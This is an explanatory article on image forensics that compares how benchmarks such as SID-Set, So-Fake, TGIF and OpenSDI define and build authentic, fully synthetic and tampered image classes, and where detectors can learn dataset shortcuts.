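# Telling authentic, fully synthetic and locally tampered images apart in forensic benchmarks

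## Edited photographs, generated images and the detectors built for each

Image forensics is the study of how to use an image's data to determine where the image came from and whether anyone has altered it. Researchers build detectors, which are programs that classify images, and compare them on benchmarks, which are large collections of images with known histories. For most of the field's history, detectors have given one of two verdicts, such as real or fake. Since 2024, a few benchmarks have used three categories: authentic, fully synthetic and tampered.

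*SIDA* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the three classes with a photograph of a large fluffy cat on a wooden table. The unaltered photograph is an authentic image. If someone types its caption into an image generator, the result may also show a fluffy cat on a wooden table, but it is a fully synthetic image because the model produced every pixel. If someone instead marks the outline of the cat in the original photograph and has a generative editor replace it with a dog, the result is a tampered image, in which only the dog is generated. All three can look equally convincing on a phone screen, so a detector has to rely on traces that the eye misses.

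### What a camera leaves in a file

*Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020), a review of the field, explains that a digital camera leaves traces in an image at almost every step of producing it. Each element of the sensor sits behind a colour filter and records only red, green or blue. The camera's software fills in the missing colours at each pixel from neighbouring pixels, which leaves a faint periodic pattern across the image. The pattern varies with the camera model, so a patch from another model can stand out.

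Manufacturing flaws make each element of a camera's sensor respond to light slightly more or less than it should, and these deviations stay the same over time. The resulting noise pattern (photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU) identifies the individual camera. An analyst who has the camera, or enough of its pictures, can estimate the pattern by averaging the noise in many shots, then look for it in a suspect photograph. A region where the pattern is missing probably came from somewhere else. Verdoliva rates the method as extremely powerful because it works for every kind of edit. However, the analyst seldom has the camera, and the signal is weak enough for ordinary image content to obscure it.

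JPEG compression, usually the camera's last step, processes the picture in small square blocks and leaves a faint grid along their edges. An object pasted in from another JPEG has its own grid, which rarely lines up with the one around it. If the file is saved again after the edit, the untouched part of the picture shows signs of two compressions and the new part does not. These traces are fragile, though. In Verdoliva's examples, JPEG-based methods correctly located two forgeries, then failed badly once the images were lightly compressed again or reduced to 90% of their size. Social networks routinely recompress and shrink pictures.

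### How a generator makes a picture, and how it edits one

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced latent diffusion, the design that Stable Diffusion and many other generators follow. This design has two separately trained parts.

The first is an autoencoder. Its encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses an image $x$ into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent code $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and its decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns a code back into an image. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512 × 512 pixel image becomes a 64 × 64 grid. The reconstruction, $\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x))$, closely resembles the original but doesn't match it exactly. Rombach and colleagues describe the loss of quality as very small at a factor of 4, but warn against relying on the method for tasks that need pixel-level accuracy.

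The second part is a denoising network that works entirely on codes. During training, the researchers take the code of a real image, add a random amount of noise $\epsilon$ to get a noisy code $z_t$, and have the network estimate the noise from $z_t$, the noise level $t$ and a caption $y$ that a text encoder $\tau_\theta$ has turned into numbers. Training adjusts the network to make the average squared error small:

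$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y))\big\|_2^2$$

The program generates a picture by starting from a code of pure noise and removing the estimated noise over many steps (200 in some of the paper's text-to-image examples), using the caption to guide each step. A decoder then converts the result into the finished image in one pass. Because no lens, colour filter or sensor is involved, the image has none of the marks they leave, though the generator may leave its own.

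Editing uses the same method with one more input. Inpainting means filling a chosen region of an image with new content, either to repair damage or to replace something unwanted. The user supplies a mask, which marks the pixels to replace. The network receives information about the rest of the picture alongside the noisy code, so that the new content fits its surroundings. Some tools paste only the filled region back into the photograph and others return the whole decoded picture, which makes a large difference to a detector. The results were persuasive early on. When Rombach and colleagues showed people a true photograph next to an inpainted version, people preferred the inpainted one 21% of the time, where 50% would have meant no preference.

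The mask that guides the edit also records where the edit is, so benchmark builders can use it to label the tampered region without extra work.

### Training and testing a detector

Most modern detectors are neural network classifiers, which give an image a score for each possible label. To train one, researchers feed it many labelled images, measure how far its scores are from the labels, and adjust its weights to reduce the error. To test it, they freeze the weights and count how often it is right on images kept out of training.

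A classifier can only return answers from its own list, so a network with two outputs will assign every picture to one of them, including kinds of picture that its training never covered. Its test score also holds only for images like those in the test. If the test images come from the same cameras and generators as the training images, even a near-perfect score is weak evidence of how the detector will do on other images.

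### Two traditions, each with half of the fakes

Forgery localization is the older line of work. Its typical fakes were splices, where the forger copied an object from another photograph, and copy-moves, where the object came from elsewhere in the same photograph. Forgers also removed objects by extending the background over them, an early form of inpainting. Researchers wanted to know whether and where someone had altered a photograph, so the ideal output was a mask of the altered region.

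The early datasets were small, and some had serious faults. The Columbia colour set of 2006 has 180 spliced images. Verdoliva advises against using it at all because the forgeries are plainly visible, the pasted regions were not smoothed or adjusted, and the images come from only four cameras. The larger second version of the 2013 CASIA dataset has a subtler flaw. Its makers saved the tampered images at a higher JPEG quality than the authentic ones, so a classifier can score well by learning the difference in compression instead of signs of tampering. Results from the period reflect such problems. Accuracy reached about 94% in a 2013 competition, but detectors tested on a dataset unrelated to their training data sometimes fell close to 50%, or chance.

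Synthetic image detection developed later, alongside generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a real-or-fake classifier, often called CNNSpot, on 720,000 images, half of them real and half generated by a single GAN, ProGAN. They tested it on 11 generators, and it generalized well to most of them. On StyleGAN2, which came out after they had first written the paper, its average precision was 99.1%, where chance is 50%.

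Diffusion models made the problem harder again. *GenImage* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) paired the photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories, with images of the same categories from eight generators. A standard network trained and tested on images from the same generator was right more than 98.5% of the time. After training on Stable Diffusion V1.4, it was right 99.7% of the time on the closely related V1.5, but only 54.9% of the time on Midjourney.

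| Dataset | Year | Real images | Fake images | Kind of fake | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia (colour) | 2006 | 182 | 180 | Splices | Label and mask |
| CASIA v1 | 2013 | 800 | 921 | Splices, copy-moves | Label and mask |
| CASIA v2 | 2013 | 7,200 | 5,123 | Splices, copy-moves | Label and mask |
| CNNSpot | 2019 | 362,000 | 362,000 | Mostly GAN output | Label only |
| GenImage | 2023 | 1,331,167 | 1,350,000 | Diffusion and GAN output | Label only |

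Neither field dealt much with the other's kind of fake. Many localization methods assume that most of a picture is untouched and search for the part that differs, but a fully generated image has no untouched part to compare against. Wang and colleagues' detector for generated images did no better than chance on faces reshaped with a Photoshop tool.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, found a similar gap with newer detectors and newer fakes. They trained 11 detectors on output from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion and tested them on images including face swaps, where a generated face replaces the one in a photograph. A plain ResNet-50 caught none of the swaps from three tools, while correctly classifying more than 92% of the real images. SAFE, a stronger detector, caught 91.2% of the images from one GAN not used in training,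 but only 0.8% of the swaps from a tool called BlendFace. The training images showed only cars, cats, chairs and horses, so the lack of faces probably explains some of the missed swaps. SAFE also missed most of the faces in one set generated entirely by a GAN.

The division seems to come more from habit than from any technical barrier. In *ForensicHub*, Du, Zhu and colleagues retrained several localization networks on fully synthetic images and tested them on GenImage. The best had an average AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.890 for the best detector designed for synthetic images. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random real image, so 0.5 is guessing.) The two fields stayed separate because their researchers collected different data and asked different questions about it. Benchmarks with only real and generated classes are still in regular use. *AI-GenBench*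 (2025) is one, covering 36 generators, and *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) includes GenImage among its tests.

### Why two answers became too few

Someone checking a picture from social media does not know beforehand which kind of fake it might be. Huang and colleagues give this as a reason for building SID-Set, their three-class benchmark, and Du and colleagues make the same point about users of detectors in general. With a separate detector for each kind, the checker has to guess the kind before choosing a detector.

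The obvious remedy is to run both a synthetic image detector and a localization tool. Verdoliva argued in 2020 that any reliable system would have to combine several tools, since each becomes useless once its assumptions fail, but she also found that very different outputs are hard to combine. If the detector returns a low score and the localization tool highlights a small patch, the patch could be an edit or a false alarm, and neither tool was designed to determine which.

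Another option is to pool every kind of fake under one label and train a single real-or-fake detector. Du and colleagues tried this with equal numbers of images from four areas of forensics. Swin, a general-purpose vision network, reached an AUROC of 0.999 on GenImage but only 0.631 on IMD2020, a set of manually edited photographs. The comparison favours GenImage because it was part of the training data and IMD2020 was not. Shrinking every picture to 256 × 256 pixels will also have removed some of the fine traces of editing. Another detector, Effort, reached 0.861 on IMD2020, so pooling can do better than Swin's result suggests. However, even a perfect pooled detector would not distinguish generated images from edited photographs, which call for different responses.

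After the civil rights attorney Nekima Levy Armstrong was arrested in January 2026, for example, the White House posted a photograph in which she appears to be sobbing as officers lead her away. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* reports that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had already posted a version in which her expression is neutral. The arrest was real, but the tears were fake. Labeling the image "fake" could lead people to doubt the arrest, while labeling it "real" would imply that she was crying. The accurate label would have been "tampered", with a mask marking the face as the altered region.

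A high score from a two-way detector can hide whether an image is fully synthetic or a tampered photograph. In December 2026 fact-checkers examined a picture of Donald Trump walking with the late John F. Kennedy Jr. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Showing Donald Trump Walking With JFK Jr. Is AI-Generated* (2026) reports that two online tools put the likelihood of AI-generated content at 99% or more. Both were right, but their scores gave no indication that there was also a genuine photograph, from June 2025, showing Trump alone. For a tampered image, finding the original is often the most useful next step. It settled the case in Lead Stories' *ALTERED Image Shows Shadow Mustache On AfD Leader Alice Weidel* (2026), where the 2016 original has the microphone but no shadow on her lip.

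A fully synthetic image has no original to find, and identifying it as synthetic doesn't settle whether the event it shows happened. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) concerns an AI-generated picture of a robbery that nobody had confirmed. The robbery may still have happened, but the picture is not evidence of it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Real or Fake* that journalists, courts, identity checkers and content moderators need to know what changed in an image and whether the change matters under their own rules, and that a single "fake" label discards this information. In *From Detection to Localization*, Gallina, Fiorucci and colleagues (2026) attribute the long reliance on two classes largely to a shortage of data, which SID-Set and the later So-Fake benchmark have begun to relieve. Three classes may also be too few. *Beyond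 Real or Fake* has a fourth, for photographs that a generative model has restyled without changing what they show, and cautions that real files often go through several operations in a row, so a single picture may not fit neatly into any one class.

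## What counts as authentic, fully synthetic or tampered

People who build a benchmark know how they made every fake, so they can easily label their own images. The definitions matter when someone labels an image of unknown history or compares scores from benchmarks that define the labels differently.

### The labels in SID-Set and So-Fake

Huang and colleagues define each class in SID-Set mostly by where its images came from. The real images are 100,000 photographs from the public collection OpenImages V7. The synthetic images are 100,000 pictures generated entirely by the image generator FLUX. The tampered images are 100,000 pictures "with specific objects or regions replaced or altered". In 80,000 of these, a generative model replaced a whole object, such as a cat on a table with a dog. In the other 20,000, it changed an attribute of an object, for example by making a dog look angry.

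*So-Fake* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark with the same lead author, defines the classes more generally. REAL images are authentic and unmanipulated. FULL_SYNTHETIC images are "entirely generated" by an image model. TAMPERED images contain "localized manipulations" made by an editing or inpainting model, and the paper elsewhere describes these as changes to selected regions of otherwise authentic images. When images are classified only as real or fake, FULL_SYNTHETIC and TAMPERED both count as fake.

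SID-Set's definition of tampering covers an image made by cutting a figure out of one photograph and pasting it into another by hand. So-Fake's definition requires an editing or inpainting model, which leaves no obvious place for such an image. The tampered images in both benchmarks are generative edits, so a good score on them is little evidence that a detector can catch a splice made by hand.

"Real" also has to be read loosely. In practice it means that the benchmark's makers treat the picture as unmanipulated, though the file may have been altered since the photograph was taken. So-Fake's test photographs come from Reddit, X, Instagram, Bluesky and Tumblr, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that social media pictures often contain compression artifacts or "mixed editing traces".

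### Two tests inside one label

The three labels combine two tests, which usually agree.

The pixel test classifies an image by where its pixels come from. An image is authentic if all its pixels come from one photograph, fully synthetic if they all come from a generator, and tampered if they come from a mixture of sources.

The scene test classifies images by their content. An image is authentic if it shows the scene the camera captured, tampered if part of that scene has been changed, and fully synthetic if no scene was photographed.

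The pixel test and the scene test can give different results even for old-fashioned forgeries. *Forensim*, a detector that looks for both a pasted region and the place it was copied from, uses the motivating example of a forger who inserts a duplicated act of violence into a picture of a peaceful protest crowd. If the copy came from elsewhere in the same photograph, every pixel is genuine camera output, so the picture passes the pixel test but badly fails the scene test.

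In So-Fake's definitions, "entirely generated" describes an image's pixels, while "localized manipulations" mainly describes changes to the scene. One image can therefore meet both definitions. A common use of generative editors produces such images by regenerating every pixel while changing only part of the scene.

### Spliced and fully regenerated edits

*TGIF* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of about 75,000 inpainted pictures, separates two kinds of edit that earlier datasets had not distinguished. In both, the diffusion model regenerates the whole picture, even if the user wanted to change only one small object. The two kinds differ in how the editing tool uses that output.

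In a spliced edit, the tool cuts the masked region out of the model's output and pastes it into the original photograph. In a fully regenerated edit, the tool returns the model's output as it is. Write $x$ for the photograph, $\hat{x}$ for the model's complete output, and $M$ for a mask that is 1 inside the edited region and 0 elsewhere. With $\odot$ meaning pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the two results are:

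$$y_{\text{spliced}} = M \odot \hat{x} + (1 - M) \odot x, \qquad y_{\text{regenerated}} = \hat{x}$$

The spliced edit is identical to the photograph outside the mask, while the fully regenerated edit only resembles it there. If the mask covers 7% of a 1024 × 1024 picture, the spliced edit has about 73,000 new pixels and the fully regenerated edit has all 1,048,576, even though the same 7% of the scene has changed in both.

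The differences outside the mask are small but sometimes visible. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the dataset with 271,788 edited images, shows a portrait masked where skis are to be added. In the fully regenerated version, close inspection also reveals slight changes to the person's teeth, sunglasses and beard.

Whether an edited image is spliced or fully regenerated depends on the tool. Adobe Firefly in Photoshop splices automatically and softens the edge of the mask, so a thin border of pixels blends old and new. Splicing is most useful when a model can't handle large pictures. Stable Diffusion 2, for example, works at 512 × 512, and splicing lets the rest of the photograph keep its original resolution. Full regeneration has become more practical now that models can handle larger images. For Stable Diffusion XL, Mareen and colleagues kept only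 the fully regenerated version, because the model shifts the colours of the whole picture and a pasted patch would stand out.

Few datasets let researchers compare spliced and fully regenerated edits. All 12 inpainting datasets that Mareen and colleagues list in the TGIF2 paper contain spliced edits, but only TGIF, TGIF2 and SAGI also contain fully regenerated ones.

A fully regenerated edit is fully synthetic by the pixel test and tampered by the scene test. Benchmark makers generally follow the scene test. TGIF and TGIF2 supply a mask for these images, as they do for spliced ones, and So-Fake's TAMPERED class does not require the surrounding pixels to stay untouched. So a detector that labels such an image "fully synthetic" gets no credit, although it is right about where the pixels came from. Localization tools that do well on spliced edits mostly fail on fully regenerated ones.

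The scene test has its own weakness, because it can be hard to decide what counts as a change. In TGIF, the model replaces an object with another of the same class, such as a real cat with a generated cat, so a caption of the photograph may still be accurate. Some TGIF2 edits fill a randomly placed rectangle using an empty prompt. These images count as manipulated because a region was replaced, whether or not the result would mislead viewers about the scene.

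### Hard cases

The table applies both tests to images that fit the three definitions badly.

| Case | Label by the pixel test | Label by the scene test |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph passed through an autoencoder, no edit | Fully synthetic | Authentic |
| Generative upscaling or denoising of a whole photograph | Fully synthetic | Authentic, unless invented detail changes what it shows |
| Spliced edit with a mask covering 90% of the frame | Tampered | Tampered |
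| Chat-based editor redraws the picture to change one object | Fully synthetic | Tampered |
| Real face pasted into a generated scene | Tampered | Depends on which picture counts as the original |
| Several edits to a photograph | Tampered if all are spliced, fully synthetic if any is fully regenerated | Tampered |
| Several edits to a generated image | Fully synthetic | Fully synthetic |
| Ordinary phone processing | Authentic, if a burst of frames counts as one photograph | Authentic |

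**Autoencoder round trip.** The decoder writes every pixel, so the pixel test gives "fully synthetic", but it works from a code computed from the photograph. JPEG compression also recomputes pixels from a compressed code, and nobody calls a JPEG photograph synthetic. A trained decoder differs from JPEG in degree, since it fills in fine detail using patterns learned from other images, while JPEG uses a fixed formula. "Authentic" seems the more useful label because nothing in the scene has changed. A detector may still flag the image as synthetic. Mareen and colleagues cite evidence that authentic photographs can trigger synthetic image detectors after generative processing that doesn't change their meaning.

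**Upscaling and denoising** raise the same problem in everyday software. The TGIF paper by Mareen and colleagues notes that people use generative models to enlarge and compress pictures with harmless intentions, though both can remove forensic traces. Whether the result still counts as authentic depends on what the picture is for as well as on the software. Enlarging a holiday photograph this way leaves the scene as it was. But if the software turns a blurred number plate into readable characters, the picture now contains information that the camera never recorded, and the label "authentic" becomes hard to defend.

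If a mask covers 90% of the frame, both tests label the image "tampered", because a tenth of the photograph survives. So-Fake's category for large edits starts at 25% of the image and has no upper limit. With a mask this large, whether the label is helpful depends on what survives. If it is a strip of sky, the image is synthetic for most practical purposes, but if it is a politician's face in front of an invented background, finding the original photograph could be very important.

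Suppose one person generates a street scene and pastes a real face into it, while another takes a portrait photo and has a model repaint everything except the face. The resulting files could be nearly identical, but by So-Fake's wording, only the second person tampered with an otherwise authentic image. No detector could recover that difference from the pixels, because it depends only on the order of the steps.

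Chat-based editors let a user upload a photograph and ask for a change in words, often without drawing a mask. Researchers disagree about how to classify the results. In *DiffSeg30k*, a dataset of repeatedly edited images, Ci, Peng and colleagues (2025) group whole-image editing with ordinary image generation, citing Google's Nano Banana as an example, because such tools have no local editing region and regenerate every pixel. An inpainting edit that regenerates every pixel still has a local region, so their argument doesn't settle how to classify it.

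So-Fake uses commercial editors, including GPT-4o and Ideogram 3.0, to make the tampered images in its test set, and labels them TAMPERED. It creates each mask before the edit and uses it as the ground truth. If an editor redraws more than the masked area, the mask still shows the intended edit area, which may be smaller than the area that changed.

Ci and colleagues edited each image up to three times, choosing among eight diffusion models each time, to imitate the way pictures pass through several people's editing tools online. They favoured longer sequences of edits. About half of the starting images were photographs and the rest were AI-generated.

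"Tampered" is a correct label for an edited photograph, but it doesn't indicate how many edits there were or which models made them. An edited AI image is still "fully synthetic" because there is no original photograph, though this label leaves out that someone altered an earlier version. A checker might want to find that version, for instance to see whether a logo or a face was added later.

Many phones take several frames in quick succession and merge them into one picture, often to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. Excluding these pictures from the authentic class would leave few authentic pictures on social media. But because no single exposure contains the final pixels, "straight from the camera" is no longer a simple standard. If the phone's software used a generative model to invent detail, the picture would belong with the upscaled photographs instead.

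### How other schemes divide the same images

*Unified Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Images via Dual-Stream Artifact Fusion* (Vo, Mai and colleagues, 2026) introduces NESS, a benchmark of 210,776 images drawn from public datasets and divided into four classes: natural, locally edited, fully synthesized and locally synthesized. The names suggest that NESS divides tampered images by tool, with conventional edits such as splices in one class and regions filled by a generative model in the other. A photograph with a figure pasted in by hand would then clearly count as locally edited, whereas So-Fake has no clear class for it. The names still leave it unclear how to classify an edited image whose pixels have all been regenerated. It is "locally synthesized" if the label describes the change to the scene and "fully synthesized" if it describes the pixels.

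News organisations have a more detailed scheme. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a body of news agencies, publishers and technology vendors, maintains standard descriptions that people and programs can embed in image files. *Digital Source Type* (2024) is its vocabulary for how an image was made. It has 17 terms in current use, eight of which are most relevant to the three benchmark labels.

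| Current IPTC term | Meaning, in brief | Closest benchmark label |
|---|---|---|
| Digital capture sampled from real life | A camera recorded a real-life source | Authentic |
| Multi-frame computational capture sampled from real life | A device merged several frames without generative AI | Authentic |
| Algorithmically-altered media | An algorithm changed the file but not its main content | Authentic |
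| Human-edited media | A person altered or enhanced it with non-generative tools | Authentic or tampered |
| Edited using Generative AI | A generative model altered or enhanced it | Usually tampered |
| Composite of captured elements | Someone combined several real-life captures | Usually tampered |
| Composite including generative AI elements | At least one of the combined elements is generative AI | Tampered or fully synthetic |
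| Created using Generative AI | A trained model created it | Fully synthetic |

IPTC's terms cover several of the hard cases. In September 2024, IPTC added a term for pictures from devices, such as phones, that combine frames without any action by the photographer. A real face in a generated scene is labelled a composite including generative AI elements, regardless of which picture came first.

IPTC's wording for inpainting has changed. *Composite with trained algorithmic media* (2023) defined the term as "the compositing of trained algorithmic media with some other media". That describes a spliced edit well but fits a fully regenerated one poorly, since nothing from the original remains to be combined. The current definition, "augmentation, correction or enhancement using a Generative AI model", with inpainting as an example, covers both kinds of edit.

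IPTC has also had trouble deciding how large a change must be before it counts. In 2024 it retired the term "Original media with minor human edits" because it considered "minor" subjective. "Algorithmically-altered media" still requires someone to judge whether the main content has changed. IPTC's user guide gives the denoising feature in Google Photos as an example of that term and notes that the feature may or may not use generative AI. If it does, the result also seems to fit "Edited using Generative AI", which includes corrections and enhancements. Schema.org, which publishes a shared vocabulary for web pages, includes the IPTC codes and says in *IPTCDigitalSourceEnumeration* that it does not declare them mutually exclusive. Such overlaps may be tolerable in metadata, but a benchmark that gives each image one label needs mutually exclusive categories.

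Someone who knows an image's history, or the program that made the image, assigns its IPTC term. A detector has only the file, and often can't distinguish a brightness adjustment made by a person from one made by an algorithm. The IPTC vocabulary is therefore a better guide to the cases that exist than to the classes a detector could reliably separate.

### Three labels, more labels or a map

The best argument for three labels is practical. A fact-checker would take a different next step for each label, and the two fake classes are easy to merge when only a real-or-fake verdict is needed. Balanced training data is also easier to collect for three classes than for seventeen. The drawbacks are that a fully regenerated edit and a spliced edit share a label even though their pixels are very different, and that a user can't tell whether "fully synthetic" means an invented scene or a redrawn photograph.

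More labels could separate these cases. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) treat whether an image is fully synthesized or partially manipulated as one of several attributes of a forgery, alongside the method that produced it. A detector could then report that a generative model had re-rendered an image while changing only part of the scene. But each extra class needs its own examples, and pooling existing datasets to get them is risky. Mareen and colleagues warn that forensic models can learn the quirks of a dataset instead of traces of manipulation. If different classes come from different datasets, a detector could score well by recognising the dataset.

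Ci and colleagues argue for labeling every pixel. In DiffSeg30k, the labels mark each edited region and the model that produced it, so a single label map can show three edits by three models. Users can still classify the whole image by checking whether the marked area exceeds a small threshold. A map also works well for the 90% mask, because it shows which tenth of the photograph was left unedited.

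Fully regenerated edits are harder to map. A map of generated pixels would cover the entire frame and hide the change that matters, while a map of only the changed part of the scene would not show that a model had re-rendered the rest. *GAMMA* (2025), a detector for AI-generated images, uses two maps, one for all altered pixels and another for pixels that AI synthesized. Together they can distinguish a hand-made splice from a generated one. Strictly speaking, a fully regenerated edit alters every pixel, so the map of altered pixels would add information only if its makers marked just the region that changed in meaning.

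## How the benchmarks build the three classes

Benchmark builders need thousands of images for each class and rarely get all three classes from the same place. Real photographs come from public collections or websites, synthetic images from a generator, and tampered images from an editing pipeline. The classes can therefore differ in subject matter, size, file format or generator as well as in forgery. A detector can learn one of these differences, known as a shortcut, instead of signs of forgery. The JPEG quality settings in CASIA are an example.

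### SID-Set

To build SID-Set's synthetic class, Huang and colleagues first compared several open image generators, including Kandinsky 3.0 and SDXL. Five experts reviewed 1,000 pictures from each, and the team chose FLUX because the experts could not tell its pictures from photographs. The synthetic images are based on COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of captioned photographs. Every prompt included the same request for a cinematic, highly detailed 35mm photograph. The team also gave FLUX a list of features to avoid, including cropping, blur and JPEG artifacts. The real photographs come from a different collection, OpenImages V7, and ordinary photographs are often cropped, blurred and compressed, so style alone may be enough to identify some of the synthetic images.

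The tampered images went through four stages:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picks out the objects named in a photograph's caption and matches them to COCO's list of object classes where it can.
2. Language-SAM, a program that outlines whatever object a text prompt names, draws a mask around the chosen object.
3. The pipeline takes a change from one of two dictionaries. One lists replacements for whole objects, and the other lists attributes, such as an animal's mood or activity.
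4. Latent Diffusion, the model by Rombach and colleagues, regenerates the image using the altered caption.

This produced the 80,000 object replacements and 20,000 attribute changes. The experts rated the generated images for realism from 0 to 5, reviewed those below 3 again, and discarded the flawed ones. The team also added some material from MagicBrush, an existing dataset of edited images. Huang and colleagues say only that the fourth stage regenerates the image, so it is unclear whether the edits were spliced into the original or the whole image was regenerated.

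SID-Set uses 70% of its images for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Its name stands for "Social media Image Detection dataSet", but the photographs come from research collections and the fakes come from generators. *Unifying Semantic Priors and High-Frequency Traces* (2026) wrongly describes the images as coming directly from social media platforms, with the compression and resizing that platforms apply. A high score on SID-Set is therefore weak evidence that a detector can handle images that a platform has processed.

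### So-Fake

So-Fake has two parts. So-Fake-Set, for training and validation, has about 650,000 images per class. So-Fake-OOD (out-of-distribution), for testing, has about 33,000 per class, and its photographs and generators come from sources absent from the training data.

Huang and colleagues took So-Fake-Set's real photographs from seven public collections: COCO, Flickr30k, OpenImages and WIDER for everyday scenes, and CelebA, FFHQ and OpenForensics for faces. Thirty models made the fakes. For the diffusion models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B captioned a photograph, and the generator made a new picture from the caption. Unlike SID-Set's method, this keeps the subjects of the real and synthetic images roughly similar. The GANs, however, mostly produced faces.

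The pipeline for tampered images resembles SID-Set's. It captions a photograph, extracts an object from the caption and masks that object in the photograph. FLUX.1 Fill, Latent Diffusion or SDXL then fills the masked region.

For So-Fake-OOD, the team collected about 20,000 photographs from Reddit, 7,000 from X, 3,000 from Instagram, 2,000 from Tumblr and 1,500 from Bluesky. Five reviewers removed sensitive images and any with obvious signs of AI generation or heavy editing. A convincing fake posted as a photograph could have passed this review and would now be labelled real. Fifteen commercial models, none used in So-Fake-Set, made the synthetic images. Two of them, GPT-4o and Ideogram 3.0, also made the tampered ones.

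Commercial editors don't always stay inside the mask. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared 368 edited photographs with their originals. For the 183 edited with a GPT model, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the requested mask, compared with 1.14% for FLUX and 0.19% for Bria. So-Fake-OOD's answer key for GPT-4o edits may therefore miss a good part of what changed, though the two teams may have used different versions of the editor.

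Quality control may have introduced another difference between the classes. Huang and colleagues scored the generated images with a program that predicts how attractive people will find a picture, and discarded those that scored below 5. Expert reviewers then removed about 20% of the remaining fakes intended for So-Fake-OOD. The real photographs had their own review but no minimum score for attractiveness, so a dull or ugly picture may be slightly more likely to be real.

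### OpenSDI

*OpenSDI* (Wang, Huang and Hong, 2025) uses the same five models for fully synthetic images and local edits: Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL and 3, and FLUX.1. Its real photographs come from Megalith-10M, a collection of unedited, freely licensed pictures. For local edits, a vision-language model proposes a change to a photograph, such as a new background or different clothes. Two further models find the region and draw the mask, and a diffusion model fills it. For fully synthetic images, the pipeline skips the mask and generates the picture from text alone. It varies the generator's settings at random and keeps only images that closely match the instructions. The dataset also includes some traditional copy-paste edits.

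| | SID-Set | So-Fake-Set | So-Fake-OOD | OpenSDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | OpenImages V7 | Seven public collections | Five social platforms | Megalith-10M |
| Images | 100,000 per class | About 650,000 per class | About 33,000 per class | 150,000 real, 150,000 fake |
| Models making whole images | 1 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Models making local edits | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Models making both | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

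The training set has 100,000 real photographs and 100,000 fakes made with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The test set has 10,000 real and 10,000 fake images for each of the five models. That makes a total of 300,000 images, but another table in the paper lists 300,000 real images and 450,000 fakes.

OpenSDI scores detectors on a real-or-fake classification and a mask, and it does not label synthetic and tampered images separately. Its design would suit a three-way test well, but researchers would first have to split the fakes into these two classes.

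### Recognising the generator instead of the forgery

Apart from the MagicBrush material, every synthetic image in SID-Set comes from FLUX and every tampered one from Latent Diffusion. A detector could therefore separate the two fake classes by learning to tell FLUX from Latent Diffusion, without learning to recognise whether part of a photograph survives. This is a realistic worry because detectors transfer poorly between generators on GenImage. SIDA, the detector that Huang and colleagues built alongside SID-Set, classifies about 93.5% of the dataset's images correctly, but we can't tell from that score which distinction it learned.

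SID-Set contains no whole images generated with Latent Diffusion and no photographs edited with FLUX. Testing a detector trained on SID-Set with both kinds of image could show whether it has learned to recognise generators. If it has, it would tend to label the whole images as tampered and the edited photographs as fully synthetic.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on FLUX alone could skew the data, but say that this "was not significantly evident" in their experiments. Most of those experiments used SID-Set itself, where the skew would raise scores. Their test on another dataset, DMimage, had only real and fake labels, so it couldn't reveal confusion between fully synthetic and tampered images.

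The source photographs may provide a second shortcut. The paper's worked example of tampering starts from a COCO photograph, while the real class comes from OpenImages. If most of the tampered images also started from COCO, a detector could gain some accuracy by recognising differences in selection, resizing and compression between the two collections.

So-Fake-Set weakens the generator shortcut because all three of its editing models also made whole images. How much this helps depends on how many they made, which is unclear. Huang and colleagues list approximate totals for each model, but these add up to about 1.5 million fakes, and the dataset has only 1.3 million. If the listed total of about 607,000 for the 27 models that made only whole images is right, the three editors made only about 43,000 of the 650,000 fully synthetic images. If the editors' listed total of 900,000 is right instead,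 they made about 250,000.

Generator identity is still a strong clue in So-Fake-Set, though no longer a perfect one. A detector that recognised every generator and labelled everything from the three editors "tampered" would be right about all the tampered images and between 62% and 93% of the synthetic ones, depending on which totals are correct.

So-Fake-OOD allows a more direct check of whether a detector infers an image's class from the model that made it. Huang and colleagues measured how well their own detector, So-Fake-R1, separated synthetic from tampered images when both came from the same editing model. It was right 88.5% of the time for GPT-4o and 86.2% for Ideogram 3.0. A detector that relied only on identifying the model would do no better than giving every image the same label.

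These figures probably leave out images that So-Fake-R1 labelled real, because it correctly labels only 51.6% of GPT-4o's tampered images. If so, the detector can usually tell the two kinds of fake apart once it has recognised an image as fake. The figures don't show why it mistakes so many tampered images for real photographs.

OpenSDI's training set goes furthest in removing the shortcut. Stable Diffusion 1.5 made both the fully synthetic images and the local edits, so recognising the model doesn't help a detector separate them. The detector has to rely on how much of the picture carries the model's traces. Mareen and colleagues list OpenSDI's local edits as spliced, so the traces should end at the edge of the mask. If the model had regenerated the whole image for each edit, its traces would cover the whole picture and this distinction would disappear.

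### How far would "JPEG means real" get?

In So-Fake's training data, 66.7% of the real images are JPEG files, compared with 10.2% of the synthetic images and none of the tampered ones. The rest are PNGs, which store pixels without loss. A rule based only on file format would therefore be surprisingly accurate.

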